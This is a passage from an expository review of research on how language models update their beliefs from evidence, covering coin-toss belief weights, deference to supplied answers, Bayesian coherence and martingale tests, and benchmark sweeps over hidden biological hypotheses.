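A simpler comparison doesn't require fitting a line. Li and colleagues picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, and followed both with the same sixteen tosses. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the gap between the estimates after mostly heads and after mostly tails was 1.6 to 2.2 times as wide with the summary as with the record. In Qwen3.8-27B it was 2.5 times as wide with the record, and in Qwen3-32B it was about the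 same with both. This is good evidence that a model's next estimate depends on more than its current estimate and the new tosses. But a difference in gaps doesn't always mean that the belief weights differ. For Llama-3.1-8B the two weights were 21 and 22, so the difference must come mostly from the way its estimates compress the evidence in a record, both old and new.

No fixed number of observations is the correct weight for a stated rate. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports that the probability of heads is 0.25, and that a wrong report carries no information. An ideal listener initially predicts heads with probability 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.26. If twelve of the next sixteen tosses are heads, the probability that the source was right falls to about 1%, and the predicted probability of heads rises to 0.72. If only four are heads, the listener's trust in the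 source rises. The listener should hold the belief firmly until the evidence contradicts it and then drop it. In the expected-count answers, Qwen3-32B was the only one of the six models that both gave an unreliable source less credit from the start and dropped its claim faster. Llama-3.1-8B never revised a stated rate when asked for an expected count, but treated it as worth 54 tosses when asked about the next toss.

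### An answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the probability afresh for each answer, from whatever parts of the text they attend to, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. A model's belief weight would then depend on what it attends to each time, which would explain why the layout of the text and the wording of the question matter so much.

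One test of this idea hid the first 48 outcomes of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record. Llama-3.1-8B had already processed the last 16 outcomes while the first 48 were visible, so it could in principle have carried a count forward. But its belief weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, and the record's influence on its current prediction fell to about a third of its previous level. The model evidently needed direct access to the early outcomes. The test can't rule out a separate store of belief weight that works only in combination with the record's content.

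Steering results in two models fit the same account. A single change to the activations at the end of a record made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B predict much as they would after a record with more heads or more tails. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of this effect, leaving at most 12% of it in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B. After the same number of tosses, 42% and 43% of the effect of real records remained. A library passage used to control for the length of the tosses did not remove the steering effect, so the evidence from the tosses must have done so.

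Qwen3.8-27B is an exception. It kept 34 to 61% of the steered content, more than the 29% it kept from a real record. This might be because three quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back over the text, but the researchers steered no other model of this kind.

They also tried to increase the weight of the belief directly. They took the average difference in activations between records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to the activations for the short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the belief from the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 observations, compared with 17 for the long one. Transplanting activations from the end of the long record didn't increase the weight either.

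When Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering, they usually counted the old tosses, added the new ones and worked out the proportion. With the counts written down, the same 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 observations, whether they came as a record or as a summary. The answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. In 179 of the 183 reasoning texts where Qwen3.8-27B's miscount changed the result, it gave the answer that its own count implied. Updating a written count is a good way to get the right answer, but it shows little about how the model would weigh evidence that it can't count.

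Three commercial models did better than most of the open ones, even with little or no reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol treated records of 64 tosses as worth 67 to 72 tosses, but summaries as worth only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon treated both as worth 58 to 64, though it still reasoned on 5% of the prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 treated both as worth 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. The finding that scale did not help therefore applies to nine open models that answer directly, and it may not extend to the strongest systems.

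### One model, anchored and responsive

The most troubling result for an observation sweep is that the same model can appear to ignore evidence or respond strongly to it, depending on the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B shows this even before it has seen any record. When the question was how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, its prior was worth 887 tosses. At that weight, seeing 75% heads instead of 25% in sixteen tosses raises the estimate by less than one head. In its continuations, the prior was worth 14 tosses, and the same change raises the probability of heads by about 27 percentage points. A tester who used only the first question would conclude that the model was severely anchored to its prior.

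Layout has an equally large effect. Li and colleagues added sixteen tosses to a record of 64, either on a separate line labelled as new observations or at the end of the record's existing line. With the separate line, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation responded to the new tosses with a slope of 0.36, nearly twice the correct 0.20. With the single line, the slope was zero. Qwen3-8B's slope was 0.71 with the separate line and 0.08 with the single line.

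This also changes how we should interpret the coin tests in which Gupta and colleagues found that models rely mainly on recent flips. They wrote the flips out as a long sentence. When Li and colleagues used that format, the last fifty flips had far more influence than the first fifty, as expected. But when the flips were in a plain list of letters, the newest sixteen had no effect on the same Llama model. How much the model relies on recent flips must therefore depend partly on how the tester writes them.

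Sixteen new tosses generally moved the estimates about twice as far when the prompt gave their counts as when it listed the outcomes. A sweep that lists observations at low levels and summarises them at high ones could therefore produce a rising curve without any real increase in evidence. The coin test by Samanta and colleagues mixes the two forms by including running totals at every step, so its results may not apply to observations without totals.

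A tester can guard against these effects by keeping the form of the evidence fixed across levels and repeating part of the sweep with a different layout and a second, equivalent question. If the curve stays flat in every version, anchoring becomes a much better explanation. The goal-recognition sweep used one layout and one question, and nobody has checked whether GPT-4o would have done just as badly with others.

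The tester can also add the same new observations to different levels of earlier evidence and measure how far each prediction moves. That would indicate how firmly the model holds its belief at each level, which an ordinary curve doesn't show.

### When the evidence is somebody's answer

People and software tools often give a model a conclusion instead of observations. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, study how such conclusions affect the model's own beliefs. In one example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. The model has to combine this result with its prior beliefs about both answers.

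Their experiments cover twelve open models, eight subject areas and more than ten million trials. For each problem they first measure the probabilities a model gives to possible answers with no outside help. Then they put a candidate answer in the prompt, either as a tool's output or in a sentence from the user, and measure the probabilities again. They describe the change with this law:

$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = k\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \text{tilt}$$

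Here *v* is the supplied answer, *y* is an alternative, *q* is the model's probability before the message and *p* is its probability afterwards. The tilt is how strongly the message pushes the model toward *v*. The prior weight *k* is the share of the model's earlier log-odds that it keeps. This weight is a multiplier, whereas belief weight is a number of observations. Under Bayes' rule *k* is 1, as is β in the economists' updating formula.

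Suppose the model at first favours 127 over 137 by 20 to 1, so that the log-odds of 137 are −3.0. If the calculator's report is worth +3.0, a Bayesian ends at zero, with the two answers equally likely. A model with a *k* of 0.4 starts from −1.2 and ends at +1.8, so it favours the wrong answer by 6 to 1 even though it gave the report the right weight.

Kawada and Kellis estimated *k* by supplying several wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem and measuring how closely the log-odds afterwards followed the log-odds before. In nine models, *k* was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower for tool outputs (0.00 to 0.44) than for user sentences (0.30 to 0.85) in every model. Gemma-4-E4B kept none of its earlier preference between the supplied answer and the correct one when a tool supplied the answer, and 60% when a user supplied the same number.

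### Why this is the opposite of anchoring

These models throw away much of their prior, whereas an anchored model keeps too much of it. They still accept an answer more readily if they already favoured it. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common mistake 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. This preference doesn't by itself indicate anchoring, because a Bayesian would show it too. With a *k* of 1, a Bayesian's final log-odds would depend even more strongly on the earlier ones.

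A *k* below 1 could be sensible for two reasons. One is that the models' first probabilities may be overconfident. On most of the problems where a model had a favourite wrong answer, it gave that answer more support than the truth, typically by odds of at least 18 to 1. A model whose first probabilities are this unreliable should discount them. The other is that the model may expect people to make the same mistakes it makes. A popular mistake is then weaker evidence than an unusual answer, which alone would pull the measured *k* below 1. This second reason applies better to users than to calculators, but calculators reduced *k* more.

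The models also accepted too readily answers that they could identify as wrong. In a set of logic puzzles, they adopted 93 to 100% of the invalid solutions that they had rejected when asked only to check them. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when checking them, but later adopted them all. Low confidence in its own first guess can't justify this, because it could have checked the supplied answer.

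None of this shows that the same models would update well on a series of observations. A model only has to copy a supplied answer to use it, but to use twenty actions from a plan, it has to work out what each one implies about every candidate goal and then combine the results. A model could therefore shift its beliefs towards every answer it receives and still learn nothing from the plan.

A supplied answer can also be much stronger evidence than a single observation. A red chip from the bags adds 0.85 to the log-odds. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong numbers, its report adds ln 9 + ln 100, or 6.8, because it would rarely give that number by mistake. So a large change of mind after one message can be correct. But the tilts that Kawada and Kellis measured ranged from 7 to 36, and the top of that range is hard to justify. Even with a million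 possible errors, a tilt of 36 would require a source that is wrong only about once in four billion answers.

How much trust a message deserves also depends on who sent it, which isn't an issue when chips are drawn in plain view. Users persuaded the models more often when they wrote that their calculator showed a number than when they wrote that they believed it. A test with supplied answers therefore measures both updating and deference to sources.

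### Hearing it twice

A model that shrinks its earlier log-odds every time a message arrives also shrinks what it learned from previous messages. With a *k* of 0.4 and a tilt of 3.0 per message, the model in the example goes from −3.0 to 1.8, 3.7 and 4.5 as three independent messages support the same answer, and further messages can never take it past 5.0. A Bayesian goes from −3.0 to 0, 3.0 and 6.0, and keeps rising with no upper limit. The model overreacts at first and later underreacts, much like the forgetful reasoner in the coin tests.

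Kawada and Kellis found this pattern with two messages. The second message had less effect than it would have had alone, and the shortfall was 39 to 71% of the first message's effect. The law had predicted 47 to 91%. Some shortfall could be reasonable if the model treats the messages as possibly coming from the same source. But later messages also counted for more than earlier ones, and the order of independent messages should make no difference.

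The law predicts that many copies of one tool report will shift Llama-3.3-70B about twice as far as a single copy, but the shift fell slightly, from 28.0 for one copy to 24.1 for eight. Across the nine models, eight copies moved the log-odds between 18% less and 27% more than one copy did, which is close to correct for a repeated report.

Kawada and Kellis take it as a sign that models are sensitive to some kinds of dependence between messages. But the first copy had already moved the log-odds by about 15 to 43, so the later copies may have had little room to add anything. Repeating a much weaker message would help separate the two explanations.

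## Checking a model's updates against its own stated beliefs

In a coherence test, a tester obtains a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior separately and checks whether they fit together under Bayes' rule. The test compares the model's update with the one its own beliefs imply, so it works even when nobody can calculate the correct posterior, as is the case for most real questions. For example, no formula gives the probability that a stranger who likes subtle irony will name Jane Austen as a favourite author.

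The test needs the likelihoods because almost any update is defensible without them. According to *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), we can write essentially any updating rule as Bayes' rule if we can choose the likelihoods. For example, the halving reasoner's answers would be correct for bags that are about 60–40. Its updates match its beliefs if it says that the mostly red bag yields a red chip 60% of the time, but not if it says 70%.

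### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare two candidate answers at a time, which avoids having to list every possible answer. For candidates *c*₁ and *c*₂ and a piece of evidence *x*, the log-odds form of Bayes' rule gives two measurements of the same update:

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}}$$

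The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the observed and expected updates over many cases. Suppose a model's initial odds are 2 to 1 for Austen over Dickens, and it rates an Austen reader as three times as likely as a Dickens reader to mention subtle irony. If the reader mentions it, the odds should rise to 6 to 1. If they rise only to 4 to 1, the expected update is 1.10 in natural log odds and the observed one is 0.69.

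All the probabilities come from the model's predictions of text. In the example that served as a template for the dataset, the prior is the probability of an author's name after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability of the evidence, such as "subtle irony", after text that names the author and continues with "I prefer reading". The posterior is the probability of the author's name when the evidence comes before it. Each measurement uses a separate instance of the model, so one answer can't influence another.

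GPT-4o wrote the data for ten categories, each with at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. Some of the evidence favours one candidate, some favours several and some favours none. This gave 6,460 comparisons, but they overlap a good deal, because with five candidates the log-odds for four pairs determine the log-odds for all ten.

The models were base models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. Here are a smaller and a larger model from each:

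| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
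| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

Across all models tested, the BCC correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, but did not improve significantly with more training steps in the Pythia models. The correlation with size is good evidence that larger base models are more coherent within this range of sizes. It provides little evidence about models that developers have trained further to follow instructions or to reason.

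The gradient is the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones. It should be 1, but it was below 0.5 for every model in the table, which suggests strong underreaction. Part of the shortfall comes from scatter, because the slope of a fitted line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the observed spread to the expected spread. For the larger Llama model, the gradient of 0.457 is a correlation of 0.739 multiplied by a spread ratio of 0.62, so its observed updates were typically about 62% as large as its likelihoods implied.

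The gradient was lowest for the evidence to which the models assigned the least probability, possibly because the likelihood of a long passage includes the probability of every word in it. A model may assign slightly different probabilities to the same words depending on whether the reader prefers Austen or Dickens, and these small differences add up to a large expected update that has little to do with taste in books.

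The order of the sentences is a more basic problem. People may complete "My favourite author is" and "I prefer reading" differently depending on which comes first. Even a perfect predictor of human writing could then have a BCC below 1, so a low score doesn't prove that a model updates badly.

### Why a perfect correlation isn't enough

Imran and colleagues also tried measuring the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates, but found a serious flaw in this measure. A model that gives every word the same probability has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any evidence, so its expected update is zero. Its observed update is also zero, so it scores as perfectly coherent even though its predictions carry no information. Imran and colleagues suspect that a similar flaw explains why, in 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to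 GPT-4.

Correlation avoids this problem but ignores the size of the updates. In the two-bag task, the halving and doubling reasoners would both have a BCC of 1 if they knew the true proportions of chips. So would a reasoner that moved a thousandth as far as it should, which in practice keeps to its prior. The BCC can therefore test whether a model's updates follow the evidence, but the gradient is needed to measure how far they follow it.

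The dataset also tests only one piece of evidence at a time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same correlation to games in which a model has to work out an opponent's strategy over many rounds. It calculated the expected updates from the possible strategies. The model's updates were approximately Bayesian in early rounds but became less so in long games, so a good score on single updates doesn't guarantee a good result over a sequence.

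When a model gives all the quantities in one conversation, its answers can also depend on the order of the questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found this in a test about doctors and nurses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to Bayes' rule, but the posteriors they reported changed substantially with the order. GPT-4o's posteriors also tended to be lower than its other answers implied.

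### When incoherent updates predict better

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure an "information processing gap", which Chen and colleagues define as the deviation from Bayes updates. The idea goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 compared the information that goes into an update with the information that comes out. In his framework, the loss is

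$$\Delta = \sum_{c} q(c)\,\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

where *q* is the posterior someone reports and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the one that Bayes' rule gives for their prior and likelihoods. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains that this loss is never negative and is zero only for Bayes' rule. After a surplus of two reds in the two-bag task, it is 0.066 for the halving reasoner, 0.080 for the doubling one and 0.323 for the one that ignores the chips. Unlike the BCC, it penalises updates of the wrong size.

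Chen and colleagues compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, which makes sense, because applying Bayes' rule to inaccurate probabilities gives inaccurate results.

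Suppose a model wrongly believes that the bags are 90–10 instead of 70–30. After two reds, its own beliefs imply a probability of 0.988 for the mostly red bag. If it halves its updates, it reports 0.90, which is incoherent but much closer to the correct 0.845.

In a test of diabetes prediction, however, the coherent answers were generally better. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and read each model's probability of diabetes. They revealed the remaining measurements in a second turn and read the probability again. They also elicited likelihoods and calculated the posterior that each model should have reached.

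The mean squared difference between the reported and calculated posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. These values correspond to typical gaps of 24 to 50 percentage points. In every model except GPT-4o, the reported posterior predicted the diagnosis less well than both the calculated posterior and the prior, so the extra measurements made the predictions worse.

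Some of this may come from how Pal and colleagues elicited answers. They read the probability of a one-letter answer, T or F, so a model may just have been choosing the best answer, as it would if asked "which bag?" If extra measurements made the choice clearer, the model's token probabilities would become more extreme, and its Brier score would be much worse whenever the choice was wrong.

Another coherence test, *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, checks whether a model's estimate for a whole population equals the weighted average of its estimates for the subgroups. Failures were widespread, and the weighted averages were more accurate than the direct estimates. Calculating an answer from a model's separate beliefs can therefore improve accuracy, but Chen and colleagues' results show that it doesn't always.

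### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

Another coherence test can be run with only a series of beliefs, without likelihoods. The belief someone expects, on average, to hold after seeing new evidence must equal the belief they hold now. If a forecaster expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, she should already be more confident today. This is called the martingale property, after the mathematical term for a sequence whose expected next value equals its present one.

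After one red chip, a Bayesian gives the mostly red bag a probability of 0.70. The next chip will be red with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. The table shows where each reasoner's belief goes from there:

| Reasoner | Belief now | If the next chip is red | If it is blue | Expected next belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Halves each update | 0.604 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.616 |
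| Doubles each update | 0.845 | 0.967 | 0.500 | 0.771 |
| Ignores the chips | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An onlooker could predict that, on average, the halving reasoner's belief will rise and the doubling reasoner's will fall. Both drifts violate the martingale property. The reasoner that ignores the chips satisfies it because its belief never changes.

The result also depends on where the chips come from. The halving reasoner acts as if the bags were 60–40, so it expects a red chip with probability 0.522, not 0.58. If it generated its own chips at that rate, its expected next belief would be exactly 0.604 and it would pass. A test in which the model generates its own observations can therefore fail to detect that the model misjudges the strength of real evidence.

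Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the first such test on language models. In one experiment, they gave each model 50 coin flips and had it generate more. On average, the last generated flip should be as likely to be heads as the first, because the only data added in between is the model's own output. In their drug trial example, a company halfway through a trial uses a model to fill in the results for the remaining patients. If the model's predictions drift as it generates them, the company could stop or continue the trial because of evidence that doesn't exist.

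Most models passed when they generated 25 flips. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for two of the three coins. More models failed when they generated 100 flips. When the data were numbers scattered around an average, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on an invented diagnosis task written in words.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that models learn from examples in a Bayesian way. The results do rule out exact Bayesian prediction in the models tested, all of which are now old. But the failures over long runs of flips are weak evidence about how a model updates, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 flips. The researchers anticipated this problem and put more weight on short runs, where most models passed the coin test.

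### Drift while reasoning and while repeating an answer

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for drift in a model's reasoning rather than in generated data. They regress the change in a belief on the prior belief, and the slope is the score. A martingale has a slope of zero. A positive slope means a model tends to move further in the direction it already leans, which they call belief entrenchment.

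Six models reasoned about future events, controversial opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper, and GPT-4o judged how strongly each step expressed a belief. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for future events, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper acceptance.

A positive score can come from early caution as well as stubbornness. The halving reasoner scores about 0.11 after one chip because it was too cautious at first and later chips tend to confirm its lean. A model that hedges at first and becomes more definite as it reasons could score the same. For future events, forecasts were less accurate when scores were further from zero, which makes entrenchment more plausible there. For papers, He and colleagues could not establish the same link, and opinions have no correct answer to check against.

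In *From Drift to Coherence* (ICML 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had a model answer ordinary multiple-choice questions over and over, with its earlier answers to the same question still in view. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the model's probabilities should stay the same on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

Kim and colleagues call the settled probabilities the model's coherent belief, but settling doesn't make them accurate. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time when the researchers averaged its repeated answers. Starting the list with five independent answers from the model reduced the drift and restored the accuracy to 78%, but increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.127 to 0.197. Using the five starting answers and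 fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions reduced this gap to 0.067, compared with 0.107 for direct questions.

A model could pass this test by copying itself. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 0.78, samples its first answer according to its stated probabilities, and then repeats that answer forever. Across many runs, the second and hundredth answers are both A 78% of the time, so there is no drift on average. Yet in each run, the model has become certain of an answer because it gave that answer once.

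### The same evidence in a different order

Exchangeability means that rearranging a set of observations doesn't change their joint probability. Flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias are exchangeable, so three heads and a tail are equally probable in every order and should leave an observer with the same belief. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model that fails the martingale test on such data also violates exchangeability.

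Language models read observations as ordered text, and nothing in their design forces them to ignore the order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that reordering the observations could change a model's final predictions, whereas a standard statistical method gave the same final predictions regardless of order.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much this failure affects predictions. They compared a model's predictions from a single order of the evidence with the average of its predictions over many orders. On 3,059 items with several passages of evidence, averaging improved the log score by 0.1041 per token in one comparison, which means the correct text got about 11% more probability per token. In another comparison, the improvement was 0.00982, or about 1% more probability per token.

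They argue that a model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. After 256 coin flips, predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were only 0.011 bits per flip worse than the Bayesian ones. This is a fair objection to treating every order effect as proof that a model can't update. But a small difference in score can hide a large change in belief. Suppose the correct probability is 0.8, and a model says 0.9 after reading the evidence in one order and 0.7 in the other. Averaging the two would improve the log score by only 0.035, even though the order of the evidence moves the belief by 20 percentage points.

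### What an anchored model would pass

Coherent beliefs can be wrong. For example, a reasoner that has confused the labels on the bags thinks red chips usually come from the mostly blue one. Its updates match its likelihoods exactly, and the order of the chips makes no difference. It even passes the martingale test with real chips. After one red, its belief in the mostly red bag is 0.30, and its expected next belief is also 0.30. It updates on every chip, but becomes more certain of the wrong bag as the chips accumulate.

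A fully anchored model raises a different problem, because its posterior always equals its prior. How it fares in these tests depends on its likelihoods. It may know that red chips are more common in one bag and fail to use this, or it may consider all observations equally likely whatever the answer:

| Test | Knows what the evidence implies | Sees no difference in likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| BCC | Undefined, because its updates never vary | Undefined |
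| Gradient of observed against expected updates | Fails, with a gradient of 0 | Undefined |
| Squared error or information loss | Fails | Passes |
| Martingale property | Passes | Passes |
| Reordered observations | Passes | Passes |
| Observations swapped in from another case | Fails | Fails |

A further check by Falck and colleagues may not catch an anchored model. It measures how much the proportion of heads varies between separate runs of generated flips. This variation should shrink as the model sees more real flips. If a model always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and generates half as many flips as it has seen, its runs vary only about 18% less than a Bayesian's would for a fair coin. The variation also shrinks at the normal rate, because the runs get longer as the model sees more real flips.

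Swapping in another case's observations is the only test in the table that detects both kinds of anchored model. It works because the swapped observations should lead to a different belief, whereas reordering and the martingale test check for changes that shouldn't happen.

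## Sweeps over real evidence

Coherence tests compare a model's beliefs with one another, so they can't show whether the model gives real evidence the right weight. To test this, a tester can take a scientific question that an experiment has already answered, hide the answer, show the model related results one at a time, and compare its updates with the hidden answer. Many questions are suitable. Over thousands of updates, the comparison shows whether the model updates too much or too little, although a single outcome can't show whether a forecast was good.

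Igoe and colleagues ran such a sweep on hypotheses from biology, with a design that avoids most of the problems that made the goal-recognition results hard to interpret.

### Biological hypotheses with a hidden answer

The hypotheses come from three public databases:

| Area | What a hypothesis claims | Most relevant evidence, according to experts | Positive results in the source data |
|---|---|---|---|
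| Drug effects | A drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells | The same drug in another cell line | About 9% |
| Gene dependency | A line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow | The same gene in related cell lines | 9.7% |
| Genetic association | A DNA variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction | Another variant in the same gene, with the same trait | Most |

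Each hypothesis is judged true or false by one measurement that the model never sees. The model sees up to 16 other results from the same database. The researchers aimed for about 60% related results and 40% deliberately irrelevant ones. They also balanced the hypotheses so that half in each area are true.

One hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in the HCT15 cell line. The evidence included results from two other cell lines, in which the drug had raised the gene's activity. A reasoning model counted this against the hypothesis and gave it a probability of 0.20.

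For the sweep, Igoe and colleagues took 256 hypotheses from each area and presented each one in 17 separate prompts, with 0 to 16 results. The results appeared in a fixed random order, and each prompt added one result to the previous one. The difference between two consecutive answers was therefore the model's response to one known result.

The prompt with no results measures the model's prior directly, which was not done in the goal-recognition sweep. Without that baseline, a high final probability could reflect the prior rather than the evidence. Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier, Ibis0, on hypotheses of this kind. For genetic associations, the average probability it gave the correct answer rose from 0.73 with no results to about 0.78 with all 16. For gene dependencies, it rose from near 0.50 to about 0.68. The evidence therefore added more for gene dependencies (18 percentage points,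 compared with 5), although the final probability was higher for genetic associations.

### How far sixteen results moved the models

Igoe and colleagues measure the weight of evidence in decibans, the unit Turing used:

$$\text{decibans} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them. A red chip in the two-bag task is worth 3.7.

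After 16 real results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.39 decibans towards the correct answer. That multiplies the odds by 1.38, which would take a model from 50% to about 58%. It is less than half the shift that a single red chip should produce in the two-bag task. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, moved 4.37 decibans when it answered without reasoning. That multiplies the odds by 2.74, which would take a model from 50% to about 73%.

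All seven models in the sweep gave the correct answer more probability with 16 results than with none. Every gain exceeded the noise except those of Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on gene dependencies.

Qwen3 without reasoning made the worst forecasts of the seven, so these totals may not mean that it is open to evidence and that Opus 5 is anchored to its prior. Qwen3's Brier score was 0.334, worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always answers 50%.

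### Good rankings and poor probabilities

The two commercial models also scored worse than that constant forecast, with 0.288 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.277 for Opus 5. Yet both were better than guessing at telling true hypotheses from false ones. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.737 and Opus 5 scored 0.752.

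A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score if its probabilities are all too low. For example, a model that gives every true hypothesis 25% and every false one 5% ranks them perfectly, but its Brier score is 0.28. With the real models, too, hypotheses turned out true more often than the models' probabilities implied.

The low probabilities may have been reasonable, though, because fewer than one in ten of the original drug and gene measurements were positive. A model that reflects this base rate, and is given no hint that the researchers balanced positives and negatives, would reasonably start well below 50%. Opus 5's scores fit this explanation. It scored 0.338 on drug effects and 0.292 on gene dependencies, but 0.202 on genetic associations, where the source mostly lists positive findings. Some of the apparent poor judgment is therefore probably a sensible prior for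 a different set of hypotheses. That prior can't explain all of it, because telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

### Small totals from oversized updates

Igoe and colleagues judged single updates by comparing their size with what happened afterwards. If a model raises its belief by 10 decibans and the result justified it, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times those after an update near zero from the same starting belief. Their calibration slope is 1 if the odds change as much as the updates imply, and lower if the model overreacts.

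Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 without reasoning. When that model moved its odds by 10 decibans, the actual odds changed by 1.3 decibans, a factor of 1.35, so its updates were nearly eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of the same model that the researchers had trained to give good probabilities. The two commercial models were in between.

Opus 5 can move so little over 16 results and still overreact to single ones because updates in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model moves by 3 decibans after each of 16 independent results, nine times towards the truth and seven times away from it. Its moves add up to 48 decibans, but it ends only 6 closer to the truth, which takes it from 50% to 80%. If steps like these point the right way nine times in sixteen, each should be only 1.1 decibans. The model's slope is therefore 0.36, and it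 should have ended at 62% rather than 80%.

Much of the evidence in the benchmark is likely to produce this kind of wandering. In the drug area, 88% of the results show no significant effect, and many concern unrelated drugs or genes. With evidence this weak, a small total update isn't by itself a sign of anchoring.

Multiplying each model's total movement by its slope gives a rough estimate of how much it learned. Qwen3 without reasoning moved 4.37 decibans, which becomes about 0.6 after scaling. The Ibis0 classifier moved 3.65 decibans with a slope of 0.41, which becomes about 1.5. By this estimate, the classifier learned more than twice as much from the same results, although it moved less.

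The slopes have two weaknesses. Every model except the classifier gave each answer only once, and the answers vary at random. The calculation counts this variation as updating, although it is unrelated to the truth, which lowers the slope and makes overreaction look larger than it is. The calculation also leaves out updates of exactly zero. The model with the slope of 0.89 repeated its previous number 68% of the time, so its slope describes only the remaining 32% of its updates.

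On average, supporting results raised every model's belief, refuting results lowered it, and inconclusive results had little effect. The models were worse at judging which evidence was most relevant. By the experts' ranking, all of them gave too little weight to evidence about other drugs that work the same way as the one in the hypothesis. Opus 5 relied heavily on summaries of a drug's effect across all genes. Igoe and colleagues say the experts' ranking may be wrong in some of these disagreements.

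### Order, contradictions and training

Two further tests changed how the evidence was arranged. The first placed the same strong result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 of a list otherwise filled with neutral results. The second paired a supporting result with an invented counterpart that reported an equally large effect in the opposite direction. The researchers checked whether the pair moved the model by the sum of the amounts each result moved it alone.

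| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Extra effect in first position (decibans) | Error on the contradictory pair (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
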